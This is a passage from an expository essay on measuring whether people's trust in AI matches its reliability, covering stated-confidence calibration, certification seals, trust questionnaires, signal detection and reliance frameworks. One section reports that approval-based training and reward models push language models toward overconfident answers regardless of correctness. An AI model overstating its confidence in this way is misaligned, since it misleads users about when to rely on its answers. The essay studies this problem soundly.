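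Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from American life tables. For the 1-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34 percent when the real figure was 10 percent. For the 20-year margin, they gave 81 percent when it was 92 percent.

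So stated confidence changed in the right direction, but by too little. It tracked real probability much better in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the six, stated 80 percent confidence on average but achieved 53 percent.

The 0.94 is not comparable with the confidence label's 0.62. LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability, whereas cue validity compares it with whether a particular answer was right. Chance affects individual outcomes, so the same confidence figures would correlate less strongly with them. Difficulty is also obvious in LifeEval, because a 1-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one. It is rarely so obvious in medical questions, so 0.94 is probably optimistic for everyday use.

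The confidence figure also depends on how the developer asks for it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and asked how likely a given answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They supplied the answers in both cases, so only the presentation differed. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

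The rise in confidence was not uniform. Some wrong answers received a confidence near zero when presented as the user's but up to 60 percent when presented as the model's own, which narrows the gap that users need to spot them. A uniform rise would have damaged calibration but not cue validity, because right answers would have stood out as much as before. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, which reduced overconfidence in their tests without retraining. Because the figure depends on the prompt, a claim about its validity should specify the prompt as well as the model.

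### Certification labels and seals

A certification mark usually covers a whole product, so its validity depends on whether certified systems are better than uncertified ones. Most research on AI labels has instead examined utilisation, meaning whether people trust labelled systems more.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark that auditors award for three years to digital services that meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. In a survey, 302 Swiss residents read descriptions of AI systems and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it. Mean trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses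 such as music recommendations.

Nobody rated the systems twice without the label, so part of the rise may come from respondents guessing what the researchers expected. The systems were also hypothetical, which is a bigger problem for the information view because they had no accuracy for the label to be associated with. In his dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) argues that any increase in trust should depend on the AI's trustworthiness, but this survey could not test whether it did.

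The label's criteria also leave its relevance to accuracy in doubt. "Reliability", for example, includes whether the provider safeguards the continuity of the service, which has no bearing on how often a diagnosis is right. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, one suggested a criterion that the AI had been right 99 percent of the time rather than 80, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". The label might be a good cue to data protection without indicating whether the AI's answers are correct.

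Measuring a mark's validity requires independent evidence of how certified and uncertified producers behave. The economist Benjamin Edelman obtained it for the privacy seals that many websites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a site is trustworthy once a visitor has seen its seal:

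P(trustworthy | seal) = P(seal | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)

The probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy exceeds the visitor's starting estimate, P(trustworthy), only if trustworthy sites carry the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. Equivalently, sites with the seal must be trustworthy more often than sites without it.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* judged sites' conduct using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 percent of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The seal's validity was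 negative, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less on seeing it, but only slightly, since about 95 percent of the certified sites were fine. The seal from BBBOnline, a rival certifier with somewhat stricter requirements, had some positive value.

Edelman's conclusion calls for some caution, partly because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. This is compatible with his figures, because sites that improved to earn the seal may have started out worse than average. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe didn't prohibit, such as sending users hundreds of emails a week. The seal may therefore have been a fair cue to compliance with TRUSTe's rules but a misleading cue to good conduct in general, which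 is what Edelman thinks visitors took it for.

### How validity decays

The main objection to the information view is that a cue loses its validity once producers gain by displaying it. A dubious, unknown website has a strong motive to get a seal. The certifier may have little motive to refuse, because certifiers earned money for each certificate they issued and nothing for rejecting an applicant (Edelman, 2006). TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

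Sites should stop paying for a worthless seal once users see through it, but Edelman suggests that this can take a long time because some users learn slowly. These users judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past, so dishonest sites that join later benefit from the reputation of honest early members. If he is right, a validity study from the seal's first year would have been accurate at the time but a poor guide to later years.

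Training can have a similar effect on a language model's stated confidence, even if nobody intends to deceive. Developers commonly train models to give answers that human raters approve of. If raters prefer assured answers, training will make models sound surer whether or not they become more accurate. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others, which found that reward models, the programs that score answers in place of human raters during training, often give higher scores to confident answers regardless of correctness.

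Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Because instruction tuning involves more than human approval, the comparison can't show how much of the rise in ECE came from approval.

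A cue's validity can also fall for reasons unrelated to incentives. A system that identifies viruses becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate, so the accuracy figure in its manual goes out of date. Schlicker and colleagues propose giving such cues an expiry date. An expiry date would also be sensible for validity measurements, because they describe only the producers, model and questions that existed at the time of measurement.

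### Making cues costly to fake

One reply to the objection comes from the theory of costly signals, which the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973 using the example of education as a signal to employers. A cue can remain informative, even when every producer would like to display it, as long as

cost to a trustworthy producer < gain from displaying the cue < cost to an untrustworthy producer

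Only trustworthy producers then find the cue worth displaying.

A high price alone doesn't meet this condition. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports researchers' complaints that TRUSTe sold the use of its logo for up to $7,000 a year to companies that had a privacy policy, whether or not the policy was good. A fee doesn't separate honest sites from dishonest ones if both pay it, and a site that sells its visitors' email addresses may afford it more easily. A strict audit does meet the condition, because a sound system can pass after small repairs while a poor one needs rebuilding. BBBOnline's better record under stricter requirements is consistent with this, though two certifiers are not much evidence.

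Developers can similarly discourage false confidence in a model by training it with a penalty for confident mistakes. One candidate is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Stating 60 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises it to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. This method works only for questions whose answers the developer can check.

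Strict audits cost small developers more per user. If an audit costs $50,000, a company with a million users pays 5 cents per user and a company with a thousand users pays $50. The smaller company may go without the certificate even if its system would pass easily. If many small companies do the same, many uncertified systems will be good. Even if nobody cheats, the certificate will then be a less valid cue to trustworthiness because it partly reflects company size.

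How much this hurts small developers depends on what people infer from a missing label. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the medium label. A trustworthy small developer without a label would therefore lose some trust but not all of it. People would also trust an untrustworthy developer who avoided the audit about as much as one with a medium label.

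Certifiers could ease the burden on small companies by charging fees that rise with revenue. They could also rely less on expensive entry audits and more on fines for failing random checks, which would cost honest developers very little. But a certifier that depends on its members' fees has little reason to carry out the checks or impose the fines.

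## Comparing stated trust with measured reliability

A cue can be informative and still leave people trusting a system far too much or far too little. Researchers who take the matching view test for this by measuring how much people trust a system and how well it performs, then comparing the two. The view comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. People may rely on a machine for reasons other than trust, such as a heavy workload, so researchers have to ask them how much they trust it.

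### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw a graph with a system's capability on the horizontal axis and people's trust on the vertical one. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, so points above it are over-trust and points below it are under-trust. They distinguish three properties of trust:

- Calibration is how near a point lies to the diagonal.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if, for example, people rate their trust at 70 for a system that is right 50 percent of the time and at 75 for one that is right 95 percent of the time. The tracking slope is a measure of resolution.
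- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right component or moment. It is functional when people trust each part or mode of a system according to what that part can do, and temporal when their trust rises and falls with the system's capability from moment to moment.

A user can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a driver who trusts a self-driving car equally in sunshine and snow might be well calibrated over a year but over-trust the car every time it snows.

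Trust can lack functional specificity too. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment in which one inaccurate system also lowered people's trust in similar systems that worked independently of it.

### What a trust score means

Suppose a patient rates her trust in a symptom checker at 5 on a 7-point scale, and the symptom checker is right 80 percent of the time. Nobody can say whether she trusts it too much, because no level of accuracy corresponds to a 5. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability can't be compared directly because they lie on different scales.

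Converting 7-point trust scores to a scale of 0 to 100 doesn't make them comparable with measured reliability. In the validation study by Scharowski and colleagues, 738 people watched a video of a chatbot that answered basic questions correctly, then filled in two trust questionnaires with 7-point scales. Their mean score was 4.57 on one and 5.49 on the other, or about 60 and 75 out of 100. Taken literally, the same people under-trusted the same faultless chatbot by either 40 points or 25, depending on the questionnaire. Similarly, the tracking slopes calculated earlier from Papenmeier and colleagues' five-point scores can be compared with each other, but a slope of 1 has no special meaning on that questionnaire.

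The 4.57 comes from the questionnaire researchers use most, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automation generally. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether it validly measures trust in AI. It did well in one respect, because mean trust fell to 2.00 when the chatbot gave wrong answers. But those answers included the claim that the sky is brown, and errors that obvious can't show whether the questionnaire would detect a drop in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent.

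The scale did less well when its items were combined into a single score. Seven of its twelve items concern trust and five concern distrust, and many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all twelve. Jian and colleagues had found an almost perfect negative correlation between trust and distrust, about −0.95, but Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70. A model with separate trust and distrust scores also fitted their data better than a model with one score, though it still fell short on one common measure of fit. They recommend reporting the two scores separately.

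Visser and colleagues give a theoretical reason for separating trust from distrust. Low trust is the absence of hope or confidence, while distrust is active suspicion, so a person can have both trust and distrust, or neither. A single score in the middle of the scale could come from a newcomer with no opinion or from an experienced user who has seen a system do some things well and others badly. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always double-checks its scientific references. This example is not entirely convincing, because it looks like ordinary trust that varies by task, which separate questions about poems and references would capture without a separate measure of distrust. Scharowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the split might be partly an artefact of wording, because people sometimes misread negatively worded items.

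Newer questionnaires for AI don't solve the problem of units either. The one in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) scores trust in a system's competence separately, and that is the natural score to compare with reliability. But some items needed different baselines for different nationalities, because people with the same underlying trust answered them differently, so a 5 in one country may not indicate quite the same level of trust as a 5 in another.

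Questionnaires may also fail to separate the attributes a researcher wants to compare. Mao and colleagues recommended measuring ability, integrity and benevolence separately, but *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) merged integrity and benevolence into one score after the two correlated at 0.97 on an existing scale for trust in AI.

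Validation studies often compare a new questionnaire with other psychological measures. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of 0.07 between one of its two trust scores and cognitive flexibility. Even a much stronger correlation of this kind would only help explain who trusts AI, not show whether their trust matches the AI's performance.

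### Asking for a probability

The simplest remedy is to ask people how likely it is that an answer is right, or how many of the next 100 answers will be right. Trust and reliability are then both percentages, and a researcher can subtract one from the other:

mean gap = mean stated chance that an answer is right − share of answers that are right

A positive gap is over-trust and a negative gap is under-trust.

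A mean gap of zero can hide large errors. Suppose a user gives half of an assistant's answers a 90 percent chance of being right and the other half a 30 percent chance, but 60 percent of each half are right. Her average estimate equals the assistant's accuracy of 60 percent, so her mean gap is zero, although every estimate is off by 30 points. Expected calibration error (ECE), which researchers apply to models' stated confidence, reveals these errors when calculated from the user's estimates instead. With one bin for each estimate, it is 0.5 × |60 − 90| + 0.5 × |60 − 30| = 30 points. ECE ignores the direction of each error, so it is best to report it alongside the mean gap.

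Both measures can be zero even if the user cannot tell which answers are wrong, and the same is true for a model's stated confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites evidence that, for many of the confidence scores used with language models, calibration is only weakly correlated with the ability to pick out wrong answers.

Asking for a probability also narrows the measurement to beliefs about a system's ability, leaving out its developer's intentions, which are hard to express as a percentage. It also reveals little about how the stakes affect a person's willingness to act on an answer. Two people might both give an answer a 90 percent chance of being right, but one might act on it because she is choosing a restaurant, while the other refuses because he is choosing a drug dose.

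### Gaps in the invented example

In the medical question assistant example, users rate their trust from 0 to 100. If each rating is the percentage of answers the user expects to be right, the mean gaps are as follows.

| Interface | Strong version (90% right) | Weak version (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 − 90 = −20 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| "Verified" badge | 85 − 90 = −5 | 85 − 60 = +25 |
| Confidence label | 86 − 90 = −4 | 64 − 60 = +4 |

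The badge would pass a study that used only the strong version, where it shrinks the gap from 20 points to 5, almost as good as the label. But on the weak version, it increases over-trust from 10 points to 25. With the two versions weighted equally and the direction of the error ignored, the average gap is 15 points with either the badge or no cue, and 4 points with the label.

The badge does well on the strong version only because it always produces a trust rating of 85, which is close to that version's measured reliability of 90. Companies have a reason to run user studies on their best model, so it would be easy to make the mistake of judging the badge from that version alone. A matching test should therefore cover at least two levels of reliability, including the lowest that users are likely to encounter.

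### How often studies measure calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers published up to November 2022 for experiments on calibrating trust in automated systems. They kept the 96 that related trust in some way to what the system could do. Even among these, the most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This roughly tests resolution, so it can't detect over-trust.

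Some studies instead calculated the correlation between trust and capability. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this an improvement, but a correlation doesn't show whether the level of trust is right either, since it can be 1 even if every trust rating is 40 points too low. Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with the ideal behaviour for the task, which can reveal overreliance but doesn't measure trust itself.

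Only two of the 96 papers were about medicine. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded various health papers because these aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. They speculate that the papers may have had this aim because people generally trust automated systems in health care too little. That may be true, but a study can't confirm it without measuring how reliable the system is.

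Some of the studies that could detect both over-trust and under-trust found that people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. Users of the invented assistant make both errors when they have no cue. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people who are unsure or inattentive tend to answer near the middle of a scale, which raises the ratings of unreliable systems and lowers those of reliable ones.

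### What people think language models know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided the problem of units by asking people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

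The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see these figures. In the first experiment, participants saw the models' default explanations. Their estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' internal confidence for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. Knowledge of the subject didn't seem to help. For GPT-3.5, ECE was about 29 points whether or not people considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic.

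The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. People's estimates followed the wording, as they should if the wording is honest. But their estimates also rose with length, and longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had set the length through their prompts, so it contained no information about whether an answer was right. In the lens model's terms, people utilised length as a cue although it had no validity.

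To simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments for which a participant had happened to see the matching wording. People's ECE fell considerably for all three models, although it generally stayed above the models' own. This is promising, but they reused data from the second experiment instead of testing such an assistant on new people.

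Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's, and these were no more accurate when the model's wording matched its confidence. People could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to replace its answer with a right one. This awareness would have been more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask a doctor.

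All three models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap in this study is a poor guide to the gap today. The effect of length is more likely to persist because it depends on how people read explanations.

### Which reliability figure to use

The overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found also depends on their choice of questions. They selected questions to give a roughly even spread of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that answers everyday questions well would look overconfident on these, even if their trust was appropriate for the questions they normally ask. A gap between trust and reliability is therefore meaningful only for the kind of task on which researchers measured reliability.

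Researchers also have to decide whether reliability means answering correctly once or every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues calculated that these models would be right on all of 16 tries, four for each version of a question, an average of 86 percent of the time.

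If a user estimates that the next answer has a 95 percent chance of being right, the correct comparison is the single-try figure, because it measures the accuracy of an individual answer and the 86 percent does not. The stricter 86 percent figure suits a different belief, such as a manager's belief that a model can process a batch of similar invoices without anyone checking them.

One figure can't be calculated from the other. If a model that is right 97 percent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. The gap between two models can also depend on which figure is used. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind when every try had to be right.

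In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the nine best models met the stricter standard on 83 to 97 percent of the groups of text questions, but on only 64 to 89 percent of the groups with images. A user who applied one overall figure to both kinds of task would tend to trust the models too little on text and too much on images. These percentages do not measure reliability in everyday use, because the tests included only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

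Users can't easily correct for this by judging how hard a task seems. Across 19 types of task, the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found it much easier to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Selecting questions that models had failed may have exaggerated this contrast. Still, it suggests that people who go by their own sense of difficulty may trust a model most where it is weakest, so researchers should measure both trust and reliability for each type of task.

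## Judging reliance by the decisions it produces

Researchers who take the decision view look at what users do with a system's output and what harm results, because users can judge a system's accuracy correctly and still make bad decisions. Someone may estimate a symptom checker's accuracy perfectly and still act on its one dangerous answer, while someone who overestimates its accuracy comes to no harm if she happens to ignore it whenever it is wrong. On this view, a good cue helps users accept right answers and disregard wrong ones.

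Counting how often people follow an AI system is easy, but it doesn't test whether their trust matches the system's trustworthiness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that many studies report the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's figure. If someone values a flat at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the AI was right.

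The accuracy of people's final decisions is more informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that 16 measured it. But a user who accepts all of a system's answers will be exactly as accurate as the system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in tests of how well job candidates work with AI. It defines the "AI floor" of a test question as the success rate of the best such shortcut. The floor multiplies the information the question gives about the candidate by 1 − c/P, where c is the floor and P is the candidate's chance of success with the AI's help. If the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time alone and 80 percent of the time with the candidate, only a quarter of the information remains. So as AI systems improve, the accuracy of final decisions will reveal less about how well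 people use them.

### Switching and resisting

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve part of this problem by having people answer alone first. Participants then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. The researchers ignore cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because people might have kept those answers anyway. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

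- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those in which they were wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, out of those in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

Leaving out cases where the user and the AI agree can change how a user's reliance is judged. If a doctor and an AI system both miss a tumour, an older definition counts this as over-reliance, even though the doctor would have missed it without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the older definition and theirs are about equally common.

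The researchers tested the two rates on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each person so that it was right on only half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
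|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The increase in switching is borderline (p = 0.05), and the small fall in resistance could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 percent as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but this seems mistaken, because people who saw only the verdict followed right advice about as rarely (30 percent of the time) as wrong advice (28 percent). They mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the AI advised. Someone who never changes an answer will have a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, so it makes little sense to interpret either rate alone.

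The rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation comes up. Schemmer and colleagues show that people with AI advice will outperform the AI alone only if

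RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is the number of cases in which a person is right and the AI is wrong, and CA is the number in which the reverse is true. The left side is the number of AI mistakes that people prevent, and the right side is the number of right answers that they throw away.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this inequality from ten combined datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether defendants would be rearrested. Right advice contradicted people in about 21 of every 100 cases, and they switched to it 34 percent of the time. Wrong advice contradicted them in about 13, and they resisted it 80 percent of the time. Per 100 cases, they therefore prevented 0.80 × 13 = 10.4 mistakes and rejected 0.66 × 21 = 13.9 right answers. On average, they would have done better to accept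 all the advice. The results varied widely, however, and in some datasets people with advice outperformed the AI.

Both rates require a first answer, and asking for one can change what people do next. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to switch, which might explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used this procedure. The procedure also suits chatbots poorly, since people often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own. Users of the invented medical question assistant give no first answer, so neither rate can be calculated for them.

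### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory doesn't require a first answer. It separates how well people tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept answers in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger and colleagues use it to analyse advice-taking.

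The hit rate is the share of right answers that users accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Users with a d′ of 0 accept right and wrong answers equally often. Users lean towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive.

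For the weak version of the medical question assistant, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, the results are as follows.

| Interface | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 0 | −0.52 |
| "Verified" badge | 51 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 0 | −1.04 |
| Confidence label | 50 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 1.35 | −0.29 |

The badge only makes users more inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and they still cannot tell the two apart. With the label, they accept almost as many right answers as with the badge but fewer than half as many wrong ones.

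We can apply the same formulas to the hotel review experiment by counting a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. This gives a d′ of 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. Both values are tiny, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The value of c fell from 0.56 to 0.40, so the highlights may have made people a little more willing to switch.

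People can make better decisions with an AI system without getting better at judging which of its answers to believe. If the system is right more often than not, accepting more of its answers at random will usually improve their decisions. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

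To choose a remedy, it helps a designer to know whether people accept too much or too little advice overall, or have trouble telling good advice from bad. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people were right 51 percent of the time about fake hotel reviews and the AI was right 87 percent of the time. They could have done much better by accepting more advice, so even a crude cue that raised trust would have helped. In another dataset, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. They had little overall bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, so they needed a cue that would show them which advice to take.

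Changing the procedure may sometimes be easier than changing the cue. Berger and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions would be if a person and an AI judged each case independently and a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

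Sensitivity is hard to estimate for an individual user, so it is safer to compare groups. If someone accepts every right answer, z is infinite and the formula fails. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to each count, but with only a few answers per person, the result depends heavily on the correction.

### What a wrong acceptance costs

Sensitivity and bias don't measure the consequences of a user's decisions. Suppose a user of the medical question assistant gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 1 point for accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for rejecting an answer. The table below gives the total score for 100 answers from the weak version, and the score if the user instead loses 2 points for accepting a wrong answer.

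| Interface and behaviour | Wrong acceptance costs 1 | Wrong acceptance costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 42 − 28 = 14 | 42 − 56 = −14 |
| "Verified" badge | 51 − 34 = 17 | 51 − 68 = −17 |
| Confidence label | 50 − 14 = 36 | 50 − 28 = 22 |
| Confidence label, accepting only labelled answers | 48 − 7 = 41 | 48 − 14 = 34 |

The badge helps users by 3 points when the penalty for a mistake is 1 point and harms them by 3 points when the penalty is 2. It leads them to accept 15 more answers, of which 9 are right and 6 are wrong, so they gain 9 points and lose 6 times the penalty. They break even at a penalty of 1.5 points. Users behave the same way in both columns, though real users might become more careful as the stakes rise.

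Accepting more answers at random from a system with accuracy p helps on average as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit of a correct one. That limit is 1.5 for the weak version and 9 for the strong version, which is right 90 percent of the time. The same badge could therefore be harmless on an app that suggests exercises and dangerous on one that suggests drug doses. It could also become dangerous if the company replaced the strong version with the weak one.

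These scores conflict with the matching view, on which the badge is harmful because it increases the mean gap between trust and reliability from 10 percentage points to 25. When the penalty for a mistake is 1, users score higher with the badge, and they would score higher still, at 20, if they accepted every answer. But there is a good defense of the matching view. Someone who believes that 85 percent of the answers are right should be willing to accept them whenever the penalty is below 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7, whereas the real limit is 1.5. Over-trust may therefore do no harm at the penalty the experimenter chose and a lot of harm at a slightly higher one.

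Stakes also determine the best bias. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the standard signal detection model, in which people choose the threshold that maximises their expected payoff, to people who work with automated aids. With the payoffs used here, the best bias is:

best c = ln(cost of a mistake × wrong answers ÷ right answers) ÷ d′

For users of the label, this is −0.30 when the penalty for a mistake is 1, almost exactly their actual bias. When the penalty is 2, it is +0.21, so they should accept fewer answers.

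Choosing the payoffs requires judgment and can't be reduced to a formula. The scores above include no penalty for rejecting advice, but a patient who rejects correct advice to go to hospital could die. They also let enough correct acceptances make up for any mistake. Peh and colleagues avoid this in their tests of job candidates by capping the mark after a serious failure instead of deducting points. A cap seems sensible for medical advice too, because fifty good answers about colds don't make up for one that recommends a fatal dose.

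### Comparing users with a rational user

A score of 36 means little unless we know what score a user could have achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates this by working out what a rational user would have done in the same experiment.

Earlier research appeared to contradict itself. People with AI advice often perform worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But when researchers examined individual decisions, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. In response, Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

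In their framework, the reliance level is how often a user follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the real users' score, B, with three others:

- The baseline, R₀, is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or always follow their own judgment.
- The benchmark, R, is the expected score of a rational user who also makes full use of the information in each case.
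- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the score of a rational user who has to follow the AI as often as the real users did but picks the best cases in which to do so.

The gap between the benchmark and the real users' score then splits into two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

The framework adapts easily to the medical question assistant, where users either accept or reject each answer. For the weak version with the confidence label, we assume that users have no other information and that each mistake subtracts 1 from the score. The baseline score is 20, from accepting everything, and the benchmark is 41, from accepting only the 55 labelled answers. Real users accept 64 answers and score 36. A rational user who had to accept 64 would accept all 55 labelled answers and 9 unlabelled ones, and would score 36.8 on average.

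Users lose 5 points in total, 4.2 by accepting too many answers and 0.8 by accepting the wrong ones. Dividing these losses by 21, the gap between benchmark and baseline, gives 0.20 and 0.04. If a mistake loses them 2 points, they lose 10.8 points by accepting too many answers and 1.2 by accepting the wrong ones. These figures slightly understate how much better users could tell right answers from wrong ones, because users seem to recognise a few mistakes without the label.

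Signal detection gave a different diagnosis when the penalty for a mistake is 1, with the users' bias almost exactly where it should be. The results differ because signal detection takes the users' sensitivity as given and calculates how often they should accept, while the benchmark measures how well they could have done with the information on the screen. The benchmark's result is probably more useful to a designer here, because "accept only labelled answers" is a simple rule to teach.

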